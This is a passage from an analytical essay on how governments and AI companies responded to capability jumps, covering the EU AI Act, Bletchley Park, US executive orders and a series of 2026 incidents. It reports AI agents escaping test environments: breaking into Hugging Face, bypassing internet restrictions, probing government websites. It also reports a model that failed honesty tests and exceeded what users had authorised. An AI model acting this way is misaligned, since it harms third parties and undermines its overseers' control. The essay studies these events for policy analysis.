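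The first trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool they have just used helped them. It doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today. The programmers who said in late 2025 that AI had changed everything may well have been right, since the tools had improved and METR's later estimates support their view. But their impressions alone couldn't establish it, because the developers in early 2025 had felt faster too.

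### Who gets asked

Journalists report experts' changes of mind far more often than their unchanged opinions, because a scientist who renounces his life's work is news. They probably also report conversions to alarm more often than conversions to calm. In the LEAP panel, where everyone answered the same question twice, about 40 people raised their estimate of AI's impact by more than a level and 29 lowered it by as much. If reporters had interviewed ten of the first group and one of the second, readers would have concluded that experts were changing their minds almost entirely in one direction.

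The press does quote some people who haven't changed their minds. Marcus and LeCun appear in many articles because they are well-known critics who reliably disagree. Researchers without a strong public position may be the majority, but they are much harder to find in the record. The views of the thousands of AI company employees who didn't sign "Pacing the Frontier" are also hard to find. Some may have disagreed with it, while others may have feared for their jobs or never seen it. A survey that asked a random sample of employees at the same companies the same questions before and after each major release would show how many had changed their minds.

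## What companies and governments did after capability jumps

Officials' and executives' actions, or lack of action, don't reliably show whether they have changed their minds about AI. When a parliament passes a law a few months after a surprising model comes out, it may be responding to the model, or it may have been preparing the law for years. Political scientists have three well-known accounts of how events lead to policy, all of which predate today's AI.

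Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about focusing events, which are sudden and rare, cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and become known to the public and officials at about the same time. They give groups that already wanted change a reason to push for it. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the following year. An accident fits Birkland's definition much better than a benchmark score, which harms nobody and which most people never hear about.

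John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams in policymaking that usually run separately. Officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and politics changes with elections and the public mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens briefly, and people with a proposal waiting try to get it passed. On this account, an event affects when a law passes, but the law's content comes mostly from existing proposals.

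Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle in a 1972 essay on environmental policy. At first only experts care about a problem. Then an event alarms the public, who feel confident that somebody can solve it. People gradually realise what a solution would require of them, lose interest, and turn to something else. Downs added that the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually outlast it.

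Four questions help apply these accounts to AI: did work on a measure begin before the event, did officials give the event as a reason, is the measure binding, and did it last? Officials' stated reasons are the least reliable evidence of the four, because politicians who already want a law will cite any event that helps them win support for it.

### ChatGPT, the EU AI Act and Bletchley Park

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. But a model that can screen applicants, write poems and repair software has no single use, and European governments noticed this gap early. Slovenia, then chairing the Council of the EU, proposed an article on general-purpose AI in November 2021, and France proposed fuller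 rules in spring 2022. The Council adopted its position, with a section on general-purpose AI, on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had been public for only six days, so it can't have prompted those rules.

ChatGPT probably affected the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Council's version would have left most of the details for the Commission to decide later. In June 2023 the European Parliament added specific duties for developers of "foundation models", and its press release used ChatGPT as an example. Under the final deal in December 2023, all developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious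 incidents.

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act wrote that very powerful AI was developing faster than expected, and they called for a global summit. ChatGPT wasn't the only influence on them, since GPT-4 was out by then and they were partly responding to the open letter calling for a pause.

The rules are binding, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They were nearly dropped during the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for foundation models, partly because they worried about their own AI companies. The proposal came a year after ChatGPT's launch, at a point that resembles the stage in Downs's cycle when people start to recognize the sacrifices a solution would require. The duties have applied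 since August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to impose fines until August 2026.

The summit at Bletchley Park is more likely to have been a response to the events of 2023, because nobody had planned such a meeting beforehand. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced it that June. In November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration was not binding, and later summits gave less attention to safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

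President Biden had signed a tougher measure two days before the Bletchley summit began. His executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of safety tests. The order was binding but lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to a Mondaq article on his later order.

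The longest-lasting result of the Bletchley summit was an institution, much as Downs would have predicted. Britain used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a task force from earlier that year. The institute survived a change of government and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. When a model with unusual hacking abilities appeared in 2026, Britain already had people who knew how to test it.

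### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, some of them decades old, and didn't release it to the public. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports an independent test, in which the model attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from a first look around to complete control. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

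Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network was also an easy target because it had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

Mythos is the clearest of the three cases for studying responses to capability, because nobody had yet reported an attack that used it. Anthropic responded first, limiting the model to partners in Project Glasswing and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in widely used free software, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Is Striking Fear Into The Heart Of Banks*.

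Financial regulators acted within days. The Federal Reserve and the US Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks. The Bank of England, Britain's financial regulator and its finance ministry held talks with the country's cybersecurity agency. Canada's banking regulator warned banks' technology chiefs about Mythos by name in an April email, which became public under access-to-information rules, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, reported. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us". Canada's finance minister described it as an "unknown threat", according to The News International's *Global banking crisis ahead?*

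Some responses were calmer. The head of Deutsche Bank said that Mythos wasn't "causing panic", and European supervisors were assessing it through their existing checks on banks' computer security, according to CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, a Reuters report from 20 April. Some banks without access were more worried that JPMorgan had gained an advantage over them.

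Most of these responses were meetings and warnings, which officials can organise quickly because they bind nobody. Getting access to the model took longer. The Federal Reserve had warned banks about the model but still couldn't access it for testing at least three months after Anthropic's announcement, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Some of those banks were already using it to repair their systems.

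The restrictions also gave defenders less time than they might have hoped. In May, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as Mythos Preview had in April. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 and completed a second simulation that the April version couldn't, although Anthropic had not released a new model in between. By November, OpenAI was selling ordinary subscribers two models that had its highest rating for cyber risk, with stricter filters and monitoring, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

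### Did Mythos change American policy?

On 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It asks developers to let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearing house where companies and agencies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

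The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, doesn't mention Mythos, but lawyers and security specialists connected the two. Mondaq's article calls Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber the catalyst for the order, while Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says Trump was "seemingly" reacting to the cyber risks of the newest models. The order's timing and subject make this connection likely. Trump had also revoked Biden's order and generally opposed new rules for AI, so something must have moved him towards more scrutiny.

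But government testing of new models began before Mythos. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces it to the Biden administration, and the Commerce Department already had voluntary agreements to test models before release. A security specialist quoted by CPO Magazine concluded that Mythos had "accelerated" a return to such scrutiny. This resembles Kingdon's account, in which officials respond to a new problem with a solution that already exists.

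Opponents also influenced the final order. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The order he signed states that it creates no mandatory licensing or approval requirement for new models. It sets deadlines for federal agencies, but developers do not have to comply with it.

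Ten days later, on 12 June, the same administration's Commerce Department issued a binding order requiring Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more tightly controlled Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect at once and covered Anthropic's own staff who weren't American citizens, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for all customers. The department lifted the order 18 days later, on 30 June.

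This was the strongest government action against a model in 2026, and one of the shortest. It's weak evidence of a response to capability alone, because the trigger was a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) and the administration was already in a dispute with the company. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the defence secretary had moved in March to remove Anthropic from military work, while the NSA kept working with it. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

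### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Over the next five months, several measures followed, and OpenAI released a much more capable model.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Binding? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | No | Ended |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity | Company policy | GPT-6.2 models have the same rating |
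| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | No | Training has resumed without live internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | No | External auditors due by 31 December |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an investigation of AI companies | Yes | Subpoenas went out in October |
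| October | A federal "Super Intelligence Force" starts work | No | Report due in February 2027 |

We can separate responses to the accident from responses to capability by asking what each measure would prevent. The changes to OpenAI's training would prevent another escape. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (running a model inside a closed environment). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A company with less capable agents would also need these precautions if its agents had attacked somebody.

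OpenAI rated Astra Critical because of the model's capability. OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, reserves that rating for models that could, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that the company had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. After giving Astra the rating, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI could have taken all of these steps even if its agents had never left their test environment.

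The reason for the two-week pause in August is less clear. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, attributed it to risks that OpenAI had found in Astra, while OpenAI lists its pauses among the changes it made after the Hugging Face incident. Both could be true, since a company that has just lost control of some agents has more reason to worry about stronger ones. Also in August, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It had already admitted that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

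The September pause followed further incidents. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press attributed it to agents that had probed US government websites. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) called the pause brief.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests, a third kind of reason alongside real-world accidents and new abilities. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model failed the company's safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised it to do. The July accident may have made OpenAI less willing to accept such failures. The delay was short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out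 seven weeks later. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

### The accord and the investigation

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to read the audits. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from hacking or unexpectedly gaining access to systems. That is quite close to what happened at Hugging Face, which suggests the accord was a response to the accidents more than to Astra's scores.

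Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover the wider industry. Trump called it "morally binding". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors, though her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements for them.

The accord became more specific after officials met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines they set. By the end of December, each company should have hired an external auditor and announced a process for its internal controls. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum standards in place and "will aim" to have held its first board committee meeting. After the first deadline, it will be clear whether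 the companies have done what they promised by then, but not whether the audits are good.

Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the FTC investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The accident probably didn't start the investigation, but it may have widened it and made it more urgent. Baker Botts says that enforcement pressure grew after the summer's breaches, and the agency's October subpoenas asked for documents on safety incidents. Unlike the accord, the investigation can force companies to hand over documents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes its subject as possible violations of consumer protection law, a much narrower question than whether advanced AI is safe.

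The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal policy and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. Its aims include prosecuting foreign governments, criminals and companies that misuse AI, and advising on laws that support innovation "without burdensome regulation" (Bracewell, 2026, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). It is still unknown whether either body will last as long as Britain's institute has.

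### Cases that don't fit

Governments in the United States have not passed strict AI rules mainly after jumps and accidents, as they would have if surprise led to alarm and alarm led to regulation. Illinois enacted a law requiring audits of AI developers before anyone had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. If the law had come a month or two later, many people would have called it a response to the intrusion. California's governor signed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. It came out of a long argument over a stricter bill, which he had vetoed a year earlier, and was not a reaction to any single model.

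These laws also made it easier for the White House to ask for something similar. One state had already put outside audits into law when six companies agreed to them in September 2026. The summer's events didn't produce the idea, but they may explain why the companies agreed when they did.

A capability jump can make a company less cautious if the company sees it mainly as evidence that it might fall behind competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Under the new policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. AI had been advancing quickly for months, and rivals' progress meant Anthropic had more to lose by pausing.

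Trump knew about Astra, the intrusion and the executives' calls for a slowdown, and still rejected one. He argues that AI is vital to American interests. A president who believes the main danger is losing to China can take news of faster progress as a reason to speed up. Like Anthropic's decision, this shows that the effect of a jump on policy depends on which danger people have in mind.

The November elections changed the politics of AI, but it is still unclear what Congress will do. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who wants stronger AI laws, reports that Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators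 and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting. He thinks AI was only the fourth or fifth most important reason voters turned against the government, which is consistent with polls in which most people want slower AI development but few make it a priority.

### Acting early or late

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park and Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes an "evidence dilemma". If officials act early, on little evidence, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared and it may be too late to reduce the risk, for example if AI capability leaps suddenly.

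Much of the case against acting on alarm comes from past attempts to do so. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation. It released the model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 did more damage. It was meant to keep two models from foreigners, but it also cut off every American customer, including any who were using them to find flaws in their own software.

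Rules written quickly can also measure the wrong thing. The EU chose the number of calculations in training as a sign of danger because larger models had been more capable. Since then developers have found other ways to improve a model, such as letting it work for longer on each problem. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview got further the more computing power it could use during the simulated attack, up to the limit the institute had set. The American order of 2 June has a similar weakness, because it gives the government time with a model before its release, while a later version of the same model may be much better at hacking. (The EU at least allowed for this, since the Commission can change its threshold and designate models that fall below it.)

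Another concern is competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, warned against letting companies use safety fears to obtain rules that would act as a "moat" against their rivals. Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers that start-ups can't. Governments also seldom abolish licensing requirements or agencies, so Downs's observation about lasting institutions applies to bad ones too.

These are good reasons to write rules carefully, but waiting has risks too, especially when the response takes years. In December 2026 the NSA said unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies were "a significant threat" to the cryptography that protects sensitive information. The same week, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others urged organisations to move as soon as possible to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. But the White House's cyber office and the government's cybersecurity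 agency said recent advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026).

An organisation can't check either assessment, because nobody has published the discoveries. If it waits for publication, attackers will learn about them at the same time. Replacing encryption across a large bank or hospital system takes years, and Britain's cybersecurity agency advises organisations to finish an early stage of the work by January 2031. About 70% of British internet traffic already has the new protection because officials and companies began preparing for quantum computers long before the news about AI, so they now have less to do.

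### Thresholds set in advance

A rule that applies only if a danger appears can reduce the cost of acting early. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will gain some dangerous ability within three years. A rule would cost companies $1 billion and, if the ability appeared, would prevent $5 billion of damage. If she brings the rule in now, its expected benefit is

0.10 × $5 billion = $0.5 billion,

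which is half its cost. If she waits for the ability to appear and then needs two years to pass the rule, much of the damage may already have happened. But if she passes a rule now that applies only once a model shows the ability, its expected cost falls to

0.10 × $1 billion = $0.1 billion,

while its expected benefit stays at $0.5 billion. This is the reasoning behind capability thresholds. It leaves out the cost of testing models regularly, and it assumes that somebody will notice the ability in time.

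A threshold also works whether or not anyone is surprised. An official who had long expected a model like Mythos might not have reacted to it, while one who had never thought about the subject might have overreacted. If both had agreed beforehand what to do when a model could finish a certain simulated attack, how surprised they were would have mattered less.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds of this kind. They also said they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Companies have since acted on some thresholds without an accident prompting them. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August and September 2026 is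 a more recent example.

The Astra case also shows that the effect of a risk rating depends on what the company has promised to do at each level. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. Neither rating by itself requires OpenAI to stop developing a model or withhold it. OpenAI could therefore release Astra at its highest level of cyber risk without breaking its own rules, though someone reading about the release might assume it had broken them. The rules required only that the safeguards be sufficient, which OpenAI judges for itself.

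Companies can also change their thresholds, and they have most reason to do so when a model is about to cross one. About a week before Anthropic added the safeguards for Opus 4, it narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required protecting the model against the most sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's 2025 policy revision allows it to relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards. Anthropic went furthest in February 2026, when it removed the promise to pause that had made its original 2023 policy unusually strict.

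Some revisions are reasonable. Companies wrote the first thresholds before they knew how to test for the abilities they covered, and an early guess about danger can be too strict or too lax. A company that stops alone may also lose its lead to a less careful one without making the world safer. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something about the risk or just wants to release its model, particularly if it explains the change only after making it.

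A law can make it harder for companies to quietly abandon their safety promises. California's law requires large AI developers to follow their published safety policies and to publish any important change within 30 days, with a justification. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The law also still lets each company choose its own thresholds.
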